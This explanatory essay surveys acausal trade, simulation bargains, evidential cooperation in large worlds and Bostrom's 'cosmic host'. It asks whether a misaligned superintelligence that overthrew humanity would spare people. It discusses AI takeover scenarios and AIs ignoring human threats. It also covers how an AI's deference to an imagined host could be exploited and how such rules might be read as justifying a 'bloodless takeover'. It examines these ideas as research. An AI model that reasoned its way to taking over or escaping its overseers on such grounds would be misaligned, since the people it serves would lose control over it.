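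Other bidders may want the same resources. An AI that defeated humans in another branch might offer to turn two of its planets into paperclips if the AI that controls Earth turns one planet into staples. Earth's AI would prefer this deal if it is better than what the humans can offer.

### Whether the survivors would want to pay

Humans who survived would also have to choose to reward an AI over other uses of their planets. Soares guesses that one large happy universe is worth more than two small ones. Giving an AI ten planets would leave humans with ten fewer to fill with people, and a total utilitarian, who cares only about the sum of well-being, would refuse to trade them for one Earth elsewhere. One reader of the essay strongly disagreed with Soares's guess, saying that two rooms with a trillion people each are about as good as one room with two trillion.

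Matolcsi's plan doesn't need everyone to agree, because a small group that cares about saving people could provide the reward from its own share. But he also worries that he might change his mind. Someone who is now afraid that AI will kill their friends would gladly promise ten planets to prevent it, but a million years later, with their friends safe, they might think keeping the promise is a waste.

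The computer scientist Wei Dai argues in the comments that people today cannot bind their future selves. If you promised as a child to spend all your adult money on comic books, you would ignore the promise once you had the money. Matolcsi replies that a rich adult would probably keep a promise to spend one part in a hundred million on action figures. Wei Dai counters that rich adults barely notice the last hundred-millionth of their money because they have run out of good uses for it, but future utilitarians might never run out.

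The reward doesn't have to be certain, however. If there is a 50% chance that the survivors keep their promise, an offer of ten planets is worth five, and the threshold in the simple case rises from 1/11 to 1/6. *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* raises a different problem with making promises today. A friendly AI might run the simulations even without a promise because its own decision theory recommends it, in which case the promise would make no difference.

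### Pooling the risk

Humans might not have to rescue themselves if many evolved species face the same danger. These species could all follow a policy under which any that survives rewards the AIs of those that didn't, like mutual insurance among members who never meet. The survivors' aligned AIs would provide the rewards, each predicting that the others would have done the same. An AI whose species didn't survive would comply because it expects the reward, though it would need evidential or functional reasoning to do so if nobody simulated it.

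Greenblatt thinks this makes a small share for humans quite plausible. He guesses that evolved life controls about half of all resources, and that much of it cares a lot about not being exterminated. Even if evolved life controlled only one part in a thousand, he thinks that would be enough to persuade AIs not to kill everyone, since one part in a hundred million of an AI's expected resources should suffice. But he thinks AIs may still kill huge numbers of people while fighting humans or racing each other.

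Soares tried to estimate what the pool would provide. Suppose one species in a thousand survives, each survivor contributes a millionth of its resources, and a thousandth of that is left after finding the right AIs and outbidding rivals. The AI on Earth would then give humans about a trillionth of the universe. By Redwood Research's estimates, that is just enough for an AI to keep people as digital copies. A month's delay would lose the AI about 17 times as much.

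Soares also doubts that competent species would join, just as nobody wants to share a cancer insurance pool with a lifelong smoker who already has a large throat tumor. Greenblatt answers that the smoker might have joined at ten, before he started smoking. Likewise, none of these species knows yet whether it will be one of the lucky ones, so each has a reason to favor the deal now. Soares replies that this is like a contract that becomes void if you read the small print, because the offer is good only for those who don't think too carefully about their own prospects.

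Greenblatt and Soares disagree most about whether civilizations would tend to succeed or fail at alignment together. Greenblatt expects that even if alignment turns out to be very hard, more than one in a thousand of the civilizations that look about as competent as ours would survive. Soares thinks they might all fail, because whatever makes the problem too hard for humans would also make it too hard for them.

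A May 2025 post that links to Matolcsi's is about whether civilizations should randomize their approach to alignment if one survivor can rescue the rest. Suppose a thousand civilizations all try the same approach, and it has a 10 percent chance of being sound. Then there is a 90 percent chance that nobody survives to rescue the others. If they instead chose among many unrelated approaches, each with an independent 10 percent chance, about a hundred would survive, and the chance of losing them all would be practically zero. A civilization might even do well to choose an approach slightly worse than the best one if everyone else is likely to choose the best. This argument requires many unrelated approaches to exist, which Soares would probably dispute.

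### Threats and offers

In Nelson's proposal, the simulators shut down an AI that misbehaves, while in Matolcsi's they let it keep running on a server. Matolcsi chose this partly for moral reasons and partly because a capable AI might refuse to respond to threats.

Refusing an offer leaves the AI no worse off than if nobody had tried to influence it, while refusing to give in to a threat leaves it worse off. The threatener would harm it only in the hope of changing its behavior. A functional AI may ignore threats as a policy, so that nobody has a reason to make them.

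Whether a simulation counts as a threat depends on what the AI wants. A paperclip maximizer that refuses Matolcsi's deal has as many paperclips in base reality as it would have had if nobody had run a simulation, so the ten planets are purely an offer. The same is true of Nelson's calculating AI if it only wants someone, somewhere, to complete the calculation, because shutting down a copy takes away a chance that the AI would not have had without the simulation.

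An AI might instead care about the average reward of all its copies. Without simulations, it takes over, exists once, and gets full reward. If humans simulate a million copies and give each one no reward unless it obeys, refusing brings the average close to zero. Soares calls this a threat and expects the AI to ignore it. The humans might insist that they would punish the copies even if punishment never worked. Soares replies that if this made AIs give in, other agents would have a reason to make themselves just as stubborn, so an AI would do better to ignore all such threats. Matolcsi's server softens the threat, but Soares still thinks this AI would refuse, because its average would be higher if nobody had made the copies.

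Habryka warns in the comments that trying to fool young superintelligences could also provoke retaliation from mature ones. Another commenter advises people to promise only that they will think carefully about the scheme after they have succeeded, because acausal trade could be dangerous in ways nobody yet understands.

All this assumes an AI sophisticated enough to have a policy on threats, which a more ordinary AI that follows causal decision theory lacks. If such an AI thinks it may be in a simulation, it will do whatever it expects to cause the best result, so it will give in to a threat as readily as it accepts an offer. It would also give in to anyone else with a more frightening threat or a better offer. A post from February 2026 that links to Matolcsi's is about whether AIs that seek reward will respond to distant incentives. If they do, others besides humans who succeed at alignment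 could use such incentives, and an AI that obeys simulators it imagines to be friendly to humanity may also obey ones it imagines to be hostile.

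## Cooperation between distant agents who reason alike

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) requires only an agent that treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will choose. It does not require the computers and rewards that simulators need to influence an AI. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) develops the idea from a game that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described in 1983.

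Hofstadter writes to 20 people who think alike, and each replies C or D without talking to the others. Replying C gives each of the other 19 players $2, while replying D gives the player who chose it $5. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by replying D. But each player gets $38 if everyone replies C and only $5 if everyone replies D.

If the other players were exact copies of you, you would in effect be choosing between $38 and $5. If they are only similar, it depends on how much your reply tells you about theirs. Suppose that your replying C makes each of them more likely to reply C by an amount r. Then C brings you an expected 19 × r × $2 at a cost of $5, which is worth it if r is above 13 percent. In general, if there are N others, each act of help is worth b to you and your own help costs you c, helping pays when

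N × r × b > c.

With a single partner who is 80 percent likely to do whatever you do, r is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6, so the partner's help must be worth at least five thirds of what you give up by helping. With a vast number of partners, helping can be worthwhile even if r is tiny. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99 percent of agents in the universe ignore this kind of reasoning. If a billion others take it into account, and your helping makes each of them 1 percentage point more likely to help, you can expect 10 million more helpers. If the billion decide mostly independently of each other, you are almost sure to get many extra helpers, so you are not betting on a tiny chance of a huge prize.

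The argument is much weaker between people on Earth because they know too much about each other. In another version of the game, a postal worker who has watched people's replies for years tells you that 18 of the other 19 players will choose D. You then learn almost nothing new about their replies from your own, so you should choose D too. Every player who hears such a forecast has the same reason to choose D, which helps make the forecast true. Nobody can give you such a forecast about civilizations too far away to observe.

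### A case with two kinds of values

ECL is useful only if some agents reason as you do but have different goals, since you have no need to bargain with agents who already want what you want. Oesterheld expects many such agents to exist, because a decision theory is about how to reach goals, not which goals to have. For example, twenty sadists who played Hofstadter's game for hours of torture would still do better by cooperating.

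Suppose a million civilizations, the healers, care only about reducing suffering, and another million, the artists, care only about creating art. Each has used up the easy ways to get what it wants at home, so it can produce either one more unit of that or ten units of what the other kind wants. If you are a healer, the formula implies that helping the artists better serves your goal when r is above one in 10 million.

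But the other healers reason as you do too. If your helping makes each of them 1 percent more likely to help the artists, about 10,000 of them will do so instead of reducing suffering, and you lose 10,000 units of what you care about. Let M be the number of others who share your values, and s the amount by which your helping raises the chance that each of them helps. The full condition is then

N × r × b > c + M × s × c.

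The table shows how the answer changes as r falls while s stays at 1 percent.

| r, for each artist civilization | Expected gain from the artists' help | Net gain, ignoring other healers | Net gain, counting other healers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 99,999 | 89,999 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 9,999 | −1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 999 | −9,001 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 0 | −10,000 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −10,001 |

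Counting the other healers raises the threshold from one in 10 million to one in a thousand. If both groups are large and equal in size, helping is worthwhile when r/s is greater than c/b, and a bigger universe no longer changes this condition. The decision then depends on how much you can infer from your choice about agents with other values, relative to how much you can infer about agents who share yours.

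Oesterheld also considers the case where all the agents' choices match perfectly. Each agent should then help the others whenever it can benefit them more, by their standards, than it could benefit itself by its own. To gain the most from cooperating, they should all pursue the same weighted sum of everyone's goals.

### Would a misaligned AI spare its makers?

Oesterheld imagines the leader of an advanced civilization that discovers a primitive one. The leader's advisers recommend destroying it and taking its resources. The primitive civilization could never return a favor, but the leader doesn't know how many stronger civilizations exist, and sparing the weak is evidence that stronger civilizations will spare weaker ones too, including the leader's own. A misaligned AI that has just defeated humans is in much the same position as the leader.

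The AI might still have a reason to leave humans out. Oesterheld thinks agents can safely refuse to help those who would never cooperate in this way, since every real cooperator would still get help. Most people have never heard of ECL, so an AI could decide that they don't qualify for help.

In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden considers an AI that spares humans as a favor to distant agents who care about civilizations like ours. The AI might leave humans "a solar-system-sized utopia", but only if those agents wanted this more than anything else it could do for them with the same resources.

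On the figures used earlier, if sparing humans delayed the AI by a month, it would lose about a third of a galaxy. Suppose that distant civilizations that care about young species are as numerous as AIs with its goals, and that each would give those goals a whole galaxy in return. The AI should then spare humans if its choice gives at least a third as much evidence about what those civilizations will do as about what AIs with its goals will do. If it kept people only as digital copies, using a trillionth of its resources, one fiftieth as much evidence would be enough.

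A misaligned superintelligence's decisions might correlate only with those of other superintelligences, but that could still help us, because species that succeeded at alignment would have superintelligences that act on their makers' values. Oesterheld suggests that the decisions of two AIs built on the same decision theory may correlate more than those of two humans. But if the misaligned AI's decisions correlate only with those of other misaligned AIs, they might agree to pursue some of each other's goals, such as making paperclips or staples, and still kill their makers.

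ECL gives an AI less reason to limit its expansion. Cooperation is worthwhile when an agent can do something that helps others more than it sets back the agent's own goals. An AI that values all galaxies equally gains nothing by leaving one to a neighbor if some other AI leaves it one in return. It would gain by avoiding wars and wasteful races for territory, and it might also change what it builds. According to Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, ECL could be a strong way to fund things that many value systems share. For example, if most of the agents it correlates with dislike suffering, an AI could avoid creating suffering in its own territory, perhaps with little loss to its own goals.

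These arguments don't apply to an AI that cares only about its own reward or surroundings, because distant agents have nothing to offer it. They also don't apply to an AI that follows causal decision theory, and many philosophers would agree with that AI. Oesterheld cites a 2014 survey in which about 30 percent of philosophers favored taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as causal decision theory recommends, and 20 percent favored taking one.

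An AI that follows causal decision theory might bind itself today to cooperate with copies made of it tomorrow, because doing so would affect what the copies do. This reason doesn't apply to distant civilizations, which aren't copies of the AI. If the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, it could apply to versions of the AI in branches that split off after it binds itself.

### Whether humans should care about distant values

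ECL also gives humans some reason to help aliens whose values they don't share. Finnveden's *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* compares promoting our own values with promoting those of a random civilization. People face a similar choice when deciding whether to work on aligning AI with human goals or on making it treat aliens better if alignment fails.

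Let f be the average overlap between our values and another civilization's, so that without ECL, helping a random civilization is worth f times as much to us as helping ourselves. With ECL, it is worth

f + (1 − f) × r/s.

Here r is the average for civilizations that don't share our values, and s is the average for those that do. Finnveden guesses that f is about 18 percent and r/s about a third. Helping a random civilization is then worth about 45 percent as much as helping ourselves, which is two and a half times what it would be worth without ECL. Finnveden calls these numbers "terrible" and suspects that further thought would give a multiplier between 1.5 and 10.

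This estimate covers evolved species and the AIs that serve them. Finnveden thinks that including misaligned AIs elsewhere would at most double it. Those AIs are probably not much more numerous than the groups already counted, and our choices are weaker evidence about theirs because their minds and circumstances differ more from ours.

If we gave weight to the values of distant misaligned AIs, an AI takeover on Earth would be slightly less bad, since the winning AI might create things the distant ones want. Finnveden doesn't think this makes alignment work much less valuable, and would be surprised if ECL gave a random AI's values more than half the weight of our own. The AI that took over might also have no interest in distant agents or in ECL.

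Oesterheld considers whether alignment would matter if every AI eventually joined the same compromise. It probably would, because the goals each AI starts with help determine the compromise. If there are a thousand equally powerful civilizations, each has a thousandth of the influence over each of the thousand AIs, which adds up to as much as it would have had over one AI.

Finnveden is much less sure about trying to shape an AI that may end up misaligned. Such work could aim to make the AI less spiteful and more willing to compromise, so that aliens it meets or trades with are better off. Forethought's *Project Ideas* argues that we have reason to want this even without ECL, because some aliens may have values much like ours.

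We could also try to give our AI goals that distant misaligned AIs would approve of, in case it escapes human control, and hope that some of those AIs do something similar for us. Finnveden finds it very hard to tell which changes would be good or bad. For example, an AI that was better at pursuing its own goals might please distant AIs, but it might also be better at taking over Earth.

### Acausal normalcy

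Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, expects reasoning between distant civilizations to lead to fairly ordinary norms. In *acausal normalcy* (2023), Critch objects to the usual story in which two civilizations simulate each other to trade. If each will cooperate only if the other does, the first has to work out what the second will do, which depends on what the first will do, and so on forever. Simulating each other doesn't end this loop, but a suitable proof can. Oesterheld cites work from 2014 showing that two programs that know each other's code can sometimes use such a proof to cooperate.

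Critch also thinks that looking for individual trading partners is inefficient, and that a civilization can do better by asking what nearly everyone would approve of. His main candidate is respect for boundaries, such as a cell's membrane or a country's border. Respecting a boundary roughly means not crossing it without consent. Even civilizations that wanted to agree on a single goal for the whole universe would need to check that no alliance would form to overthrow it, which would require working out how the parties treat each other's boundaries.

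An AI that followed this norm would not take people apart for their atoms. It might still control everything outside their towns, since the norm doesn't specify whether it protects the boundary around a person, a country or a planet. Boundaries on Earth also last partly because crossing them is risky. Humans pay much less attention to the boundaries of animals that can't fight back, and an AI could treat humans the same way.

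A commenter on *acausal normalcy* who had reached similar conclusions through evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) assumes that anyone who tries to exploit the norm of respecting others' boundaries automatically drops out of the group that benefits from it. If so, an AI that ignored human boundaries could not expect others to respect its own. But the group might adopt a norm that protects only superintelligences, and then the AI would lose nothing by ignoring human boundaries.

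### How strong the correlation is

Everything above depends on r/s, and no one knows how to measure it. One argument for a high value is that the case for ECL doesn't depend on what you care about. If a healer finds it convincing, an artist who thinks in the same way should too. Finnveden also offers the counterargument that your choice gives you the most evidence about agents who are especially like you, and that sharing your values may be part of being like you.

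After weighing these up, Finnveden settles on a ratio of at least 10 percent for humans who disagree about values. In the example of the healers and artists, 10 percent is almost exactly the break-even point. In the formula for aliens, if r/s were a hundredth instead of a third, ECL would raise the value of helping them by only about 5 percent.

*Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni, 2025) argues that agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. If so, ECL would mostly give them reason to keep pursuing their own goals. DiGiovanni thinks this applies to humans and early AIs, and probably to advanced superintelligences as well. Jim, in *why i think ecl shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, had also argued against changing priorities because of ECL, and considers DiGiovanni's version of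 the argument better. ECL is not currently a research priority for the Center on Long-Term Risk, according to the center's *Overview* of work on the subject.

The correlation between the decisions of humans and superintelligences may be close to zero. People today are choosing how to train an AI or where to donate, while a superintelligence may be choosing what to do with a billion galaxies, and it isn't obvious which of its options correspond to which of ours. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden tries to define an "analogous action" for such cases. Even agents who want to cooperate have to agree on terms, which Treutlein models as a bargaining problem where the agents are uncertain about each other's values or circumstances.

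A superintelligence may also be able to work out what distant agents will do before it makes its own choice, which would put it in the position of the player who has listened to the postal worker. To avoid this problem, Oesterheld proposes that agents follow whatever policy would have looked best before they learned such facts, a feature of some decision theories called updatelessness.

Suppose a perfect predictor flips a coin. On tails she asks you for $100, and on heads she pays you $10,000 if she predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the flip, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950. An updateless agent pays even after seeing tails, while an ordinary evidential agent keeps the $100. So an updateless AI might keep cooperating no matter how much it learned, but nobody knows whether a misaligned AI would reason this way.

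For some distant agents, r might be negative, so that helping makes them less likely to help. Oesterheld thinks a few eccentric agents might do the opposite of what agents like you do, but doubts that there are many. Three or more agents also can't all be opposites of each other, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same.

### Races to commit

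An agent that expects others to predict its behavior might try to gain an advantage by committing itself before it thinks about what they will do. Suppose two AIs have to divide ten galaxies. They can split them evenly, or either can commit to fighting unless it gets eight. If only one commits, the other does best to accept two. If both commit, they fight and lose everything.

Suppose each AI thinks that, whatever it does, there is a 35 percent chance the other will bind itself. The expected value of binding itself is then 5.2 galaxies, compared with 3.95 for holding back. Both AIs might therefore rush into a war that neither wants. This could happen even without contact between them, because each may bind itself based on a guess about the other.

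An AI has less reason to rush to bind itself when its choice is correlated with the other AI's. Suppose instead that the other AI is 50 percent likely to bind itself if this one does, and 20 percent likely if it doesn't. This AI can then expect 4 galaxies if it binds itself and 4.4 if it holds back. This may be why *evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections*, a list of common confusions about ECL, suggests that commitment races don't make much sense within ECL alone.

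Finnveden thinks ECL might discourage premature commitments, which would be a reason to spread the idea. But careless thinking about ECL and similar topics could lead an AI to make those commitments or to learn facts that weaken its position. Finnveden therefore suggests it might be good to keep early AI systems from thinking about these topics until both they and humans are more competent.

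## Cosmic norms and the case for following them

If enough distant agents settle on the same standards of conduct and expect newcomers to follow them, a new AI faces something like a law. Bostrom calls these standards cosmic norms. His term "cosmic host" refers to whoever's preferences and agreements dominate at the scale of the cosmos. In a 2024 draft, he argues that a host probably exists, that we have reason to respect its norms, and that any superintelligence we build should respect them too. If he is right, even a misaligned AI might have reason to respect them.

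### Who the host would be

A host could be a simulator, an advanced civilization elsewhere in an infinite universe, a god, or a superintelligence that humans build later. Only one of these has to exist. If simulators, distant civilizations and a god each had an independent 40 percent chance of existing, the chance that at least one exists would be 78 percent.

This makes the host's existence the easiest part of the argument to accept, but it groups very different things under one name. A simulator could switch off our world at any time, while civilizations beyond the reachable universe could never affect it. We can't infer what one wants from evidence that the other exists.

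Bostrom accepts that a host may not control every region, since some may be too far away and it may have a reason to hold back in others. He imagines parents who hope their child will take over the family farm and could legally inject a serum that guarantees it. They might refuse out of respect for the child's autonomy and still hope the child chooses the farm. A host could likewise care about what we do without controlling it. It might care about our welfare for its own sake, or one of its members might care about our behavior because a second member will predict it and let the prediction affect something the first wants.

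A region outside the host's reach today may also come within it later. Its inhabitants could meet an older civilization or build a superintelligence that joins the host, or a simulator could lose its reason for holding back.

The 2026 essay that arranges Bostrom's assumptions as a ladder includes five besides the existence of a host. Advanced minds must be rational in roughly our sense. Some of them must be able to coordinate over great distances, and they must have stable preferences about what happens across the cosmos. Some of those preferences must give us a moral or practical reason to comply, and a superintelligence must be able to discover what they are. If a host has a 78 percent chance of existing, and each of the other five assumptions has an 80 percent chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all six hold is about 26 percent.

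Even the step about rationality is uncertain. Octopuses are well adapted to their surroundings without anything like human technology, and an alien mind might be very good at getting what it needs without any concept of a moral rule.

### How norms could arise

Bostrom suggests that members of the host might come to want the same things. Societies with AI advisers and the ability to redesign themselves could drift toward shared values, though human societies have not done so much so far. Nearly all alignment failures, in every civilization, might also produce AIs with similar goals.

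Members with different goals could still agree on rules. For example, two countries at war might both want an arbitrator strong enough to force them to stop. In *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, the earlier draft in which he introduced the host, Bostrom (2022) adds that a civilization might simply dislike the disapproval of others. Other civilizations can disapprove of a type of act without knowing each time it happens.

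The 2026 essay describes three ways norms could arise, each of which would produce different rules. Civilizations in contact could develop norms as countries do, through trade, negotiation and conflict. But a message may take thousands of years to arrive, so two neighbors might get only one real chance to deal with each other. They would also have trouble checking what happened far from their common border. A rule about how an AI treats its makers would therefore be hard for neighbors to enforce, because it concerns events deep inside the AI's territory.

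A strong civilization could also influence regions outside its territory without governing them, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with weaker states. It would have to announce most of its policy in advance, because bargaining would be too slow. This approach makes sense only if influence takes fewer resources than conquest.

Civilizations that can't interact might still choose matching policies because they reason alike or can model each other. The essay describes this route as the most speculative, since very different minds may have different decision theories and be hard to model.

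Contact and influence can both produce domination instead of a norm if one party is much stronger than the others. A useful test is whether the strongest party would lose anything by breaking the rule. If a rule protected young species only while the strongest power chose to enforce it, humans would still have a practical reason to obey that power, but a much weaker moral one.

Many advanced civilizations might also not want to join a host. In one proposal, civilizations sleep for billions of years until the universe is colder and computing takes less energy. When they wake, they might disagree with what the others had settled on in the meantime. Bostrom doesn't estimate what share of advanced civilizations would belong to the host. If it is a small minority, everyone else has less reason to follow its preferences.

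### Reasons to obey

Bostrom gives one practical reason for respecting the norms and three possible moral ones. The practical reason is that our fate may depend, directly or indirectly, on whether we respect them. To illustrate an indirect effect, Bostrom describes a worker whose junior manager answers to a senior manager. Only the junior manager can reward or punish the worker, but the worker should still find out what the senior manager wants, because that affects how the junior manager will react.

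One moral reason to follow cosmic norms, which Bostrom calls constitutive, is that they might be part of what morality is. *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* suggests that a society's moral norms are the rules its members' praise and blame would follow if you slightly idealized them, for example by correcting plain factual mistakes. Societies sit inside larger societies, so the norms of the largest one might form a "higher morality".

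This seems to let the powerful define what is right. Bostrom replies that even if our society had adopted the norm "might makes right", mistreating the weak might still have been wrong, because our word "wrong" may refer to a standard that doesn't change with what another society calls wrong. But if our moral words work like that, they may not refer to the host's standards either. We could then fully understand the norms the host calls right and still have no moral reason to follow them.

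The derivative reason applies even if cosmic norms aren't part of morality. Bostrom compares us to a passenger on a sleeper train whose companions all want the window open, a guest in a house with odd rules, and an immigrant to a country with some mildly harmful laws. Each has a moral reason to go along, even if nobody could force them to.

In all three examples, the newcomer can find out what the others want. The immigrant can read the law, and the passengers have asked for the window to stay open. The passengers also share the same air, while most of the host may never be affected by what happens on Earth. A distant civilization may have strong opinions about our affairs, but it isn't obvious that this gives it a claim on us, any more than you have a duty to repaint your bedroom because a stranger dislikes the color. The three examples fit simulators better, since we would be living in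 something they made and maintain.

The epistemic reason applies if moral truth doesn't depend on what anyone agrees or wants. Members of the host would know far more than we do about nearly everything else, so Bostrom asks why our species should be better at discovering moral truths than the average member. This is a good reason to take their moral beliefs seriously, if we could learn them. But norms also reflect interests and bargaining power, and a paperclip maximizer could know every moral truth and still support norms that favor making paperclips, so it is a weaker reason to follow the host's norms.

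Bostrom notes that the moral reasons would motivate a superintelligence only if it had moral motives. A misaligned AI may have none, so the practical reason is the only one we can expect to restrain it. It would follow the norms to avoid force or punishment, or to gain a reward or cooperation in return. The norms would help it predict what others will reward or punish, but they would not give it a new motive.

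Some of these practical reasons could weaken as the AI learned more. People agree to fair rules more readily when they don't yet know who will be strong. An AI that discovered it was the strongest party in its region would have less to gain from a rule protecting the weak. Bostrom raises this worry about future humans, but it applies equally to an AI.

### The good cosmic citizen

Bostrom concludes from this that we should raise a superintelligence as parents raise a child, to be a good citizen of a larger society. Such an AI would cooperate widely, respect the host's preferences and contribute to the common good, while keeping some resources for its own purposes. It might help settle conflicts between other members. Bostrom thinks that it should approach the host with humility and that ruthless maximizing might be wrong in itself. He adds that the host may therefore want us to build superintelligence,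 as long as it is cooperative.

An AI that is a good cosmic citizen might still do little for humans. Bostrom suggests that we may also want our AI "to cherish its parents and look after us in our old age", and that even a little of this care might help us a great deal. If the AI's makers had to add this care separately, they could not count on cosmic norms alone to provide it.

Bostrom guesses that following cosmic norms would mean avoiding harm to whatever the cosmic host probably cares about, supporting cooperation that benefits everyone, and not insisting too strongly on our own way. It would also mean securing resources and later placing them under the control of cosmic norms. An AI that did this might hand over galaxies that its makers had hoped to settle.

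The 2026 essay proposes a minimal set of norms that reflective, cooperative agents might adopt anywhere:

- keep an accurate picture of the world and avoid self-deception
- give some moral weight to every being that can be wronged
- put preventing extreme suffering ahead of mild pleasures
- compromise with other agents to the extent that your choices are linked to theirs
- prefer reversible choices and avoid permanent commitments

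An AI that followed these rules would have strong reason not to torture or exterminate anyone. The rules less clearly require it to leave humans in charge. A takeover is hard to reverse, which counts against it, but an AI could say the same about humans settling the universe. If the AI believed it would cause less suffering than we would, it might think the rules required a bloodless takeover.

The list also depends on which agents it is for. Reflective and cooperative agents would probably adopt rules for reflection and cooperation, but we can't infer from that how many such agents exist or how powerful they are. Many philosophers also reject the priority on suffering, as the essay acknowledges.

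### Whether an AI could discover the norms

Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be much better than humans at working out what the norms are. However well it reasoned, though, it might not have enough evidence. It may need telescopes to find out whether other civilizations exist, and experiments to look for signs of a simulation. It would also need to know what kinds of minds are common and powerful, with the history of only one planet to go on.

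*Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (Critch, 2026) proposes a way to make progress without contact. The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's work on coordination. Suppose you and a friend have agreed to meet in Paris tomorrow, but the phone network fails before you choose a place. If you both know about the failure, you will probably go to the Eiffel Tower at noon, since each of you is looking for the choice the other finds most obvious.

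Critch imagines asking every kind of successful civilization the same moral question. Each must answer "good" or "bad" without talking to the others, and all of them know that everyone is trying to give the most common answer. If the most common answer to "Is stealing good or bad?" is "bad", then stealing is Schelling-bad. Calling it Schelling-bad is a prediction about how the civilizations would answer, and Critch stresses that "Schelling-good" does not mean "good".

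The civilizations share no history, so any norms they have in common would have to come from what every civilization needs to survive and grow. Critch therefore looks for norms that help at every scale. Theft among villagers harms their village, and Critch thinks theft harms a community of nations or planets for much the same reason.

A larger population makes the most common answer easier to predict. If each civilization independently has a 60 percent chance of answering "bad", the chance that a majority does so is about 75 percent in a group of 11 and about 98 percent in a group of 101. If they are also trying to match each other, agreement should be stronger still. But nobody knows the true figure for each civilization. If it is 40 percent, a larger population makes "bad" more likely to be the wrong guess.

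The obvious answer also depends on who is playing. One reader asked a chatbot the Paris question, and it chose the Eiffel Tower when asked in English but the square at Notre-Dame in French.

One commenter on Critch's essay imagined a civilization that steals only from outsiders. Such a civilization might think the question of whether stealing is good should be split in two, because it considers stealing from its own group bad and stealing from outsiders good. Critch answered that theft between groups is still theft within the larger community that includes both. That is a good answer if the groups depend on each other enough for theft to harm both, but a superintelligence may not depend on humans at all.

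Another commenter described a civilization in which a central superintelligence runs countless lesser agents, constantly shutting them down and reusing their resources. It conquered its planet and may never have to consider whether stealing is wrong. This is roughly what we would expect a successful misaligned AI to look like. If such AIs are common, other civilizations may not be trying to answer the moral questions that humans ask.

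A further problem is that evolution and competition can favor a norm against robbing your neighbors, because neighbors retaliate, but nothing similar seems to favor a norm about civilizations too distant for you ever to meet. One commenter hoped that advanced civilizations would extend their local habits to such cases, but wasn't sure that anything selects for this.

Critch claims only that these norms deserve some weight, and expects that humans and AIs would be less likely to destroy each other if both took them into account. In *acausal normalcy*, Critch strongly suspected that AIs would not automatically discover and obey such norms. The same essay is somewhat reassuring about those who learn the norms slowly, since most civilizations would probably prefer not to have rules that newcomers can't discover in time.

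An AI might know that it had a creator and still not know how to behave. Critch distinguishes a simulation, which imitates another world, from a "digital vivarium", a home for new kinds of life. In a simulation, acting as if you weren't in one might be most helpful. In a vivarium, Critch would look for instructions from whoever built it.

### Norms that favor misaligned AIs

If AIs that overthrew their makers are common among the great powers, they would influence the norms. Bostrom writes that powerful and prestigious members of a group have more influence over its norms, and asks whether this leaves the weak unprotected. He thinks norms protecting the weak could still arise, perhaps because one elite faction needed wide support against another, or because some powerful members cared about the weak. A commenter on *acausal normalcy* argues that the norms of powerful beings should count for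 more, though a little less than in proportion to their power.

Bostrom lists several ways in which a host could divide up influence, including one vote per person, per civilization or per joule of available energy. The choice could matter a lot. Suppose there are 100 civilizations that kept control of their AIs, each with a million galaxies and a trillion people, and 900 misaligned AIs that each hold two million galaxies and count as one person. With one vote per civilization or AI, the 100 civilizations have 10 percent of the votes. If votes follow energy and all galaxies supply equal amounts, they have about 5 percent. If every person has a vote, they have nearly all of them. Bostrom says we should not simply insist on the scheme we find fairest if it conflicts with the cosmic order. An AI that took this advice might accept a scheme that gives humans almost no influence.

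Misaligned AIs wouldn't necessarily want more AIs like themselves. If their goals conflict, Bostrom suggests that they may prefer us to solve alignment, since humans are satisfied with fewer resources and would be easier to coexist with than another misaligned AI. Even AIs with goals that sound identical may disagree. An AI that wants high reward for itself gains nothing from a new AI that wants high reward for itself. It would prefer the new AI to want to reward *existing* AIs, which humans wouldn't hope for from either an aligned or a misaligned AI.

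### How someone could exploit deference

An AI that defers to an unseen host has to act on its own estimate of what the host wants. Bostrom describes an extreme case in which an AI fully aligned with the host would shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred it not to exist. He gives this as a reason a host would welcome such an AI. But it would be a serious weakness for people who depended on the AI, because someone could shut it down by convincing it that the host disapproved of it, or do much more harm by convincing it that the host disapproved of humans.

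Suppose that each year the AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a genuine insight into cosmic norms, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that somebody gives it a convincing fake. If it can't tell the two apart, about 99 percent of the insights it accepts will be fakes. The AI might also deceive itself by concluding that the host approves of what it already wanted to do.

We could limit the danger by giving cosmic norms a small weight at first and increasing it only as the evidence improves. The 2026 essay suggests doing this with a "moral parliament", in which different ethical views get votes according to how plausible they are. Bostrom's own example of cosmic cooperation is saving a bumblebee that strays into your house. He thinks you have a good reason to do this, but doesn't conclude that you should devote your life to bumblebees. Even a slight chance that cosmic cooperation works could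 justify favors that small, but we would need far better evidence before letting a guess about what the host wants decide a civilization's future.

### Testing language models

*Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, a project by the essay's author, tested whether language models would favor the host if their instructions told them to. It began with a 37-clause constitution, a set of written principles for an AI, modeled on an early one from Anthropic. Six AI "delegates" proposed amendments to each clause. Five represented Kantian, consequentialist, contractualist, virtue-based and Japanese Buddhist ethics, and the sixth represented the cosmic host. Another model then combined the amendments into final constitutions, including one that assumed a 10 percent chance that the host exists and one that assumed a 90 percent chance. Both relied heavily on evidential cooperation in large worlds.

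Models were then given 30 dilemmas based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous stories. In each, they chose between putting human welfare first, reducing suffering and following the host's presumed wishes. The constitution was included in the prompt. Most models answered each dilemma three times.

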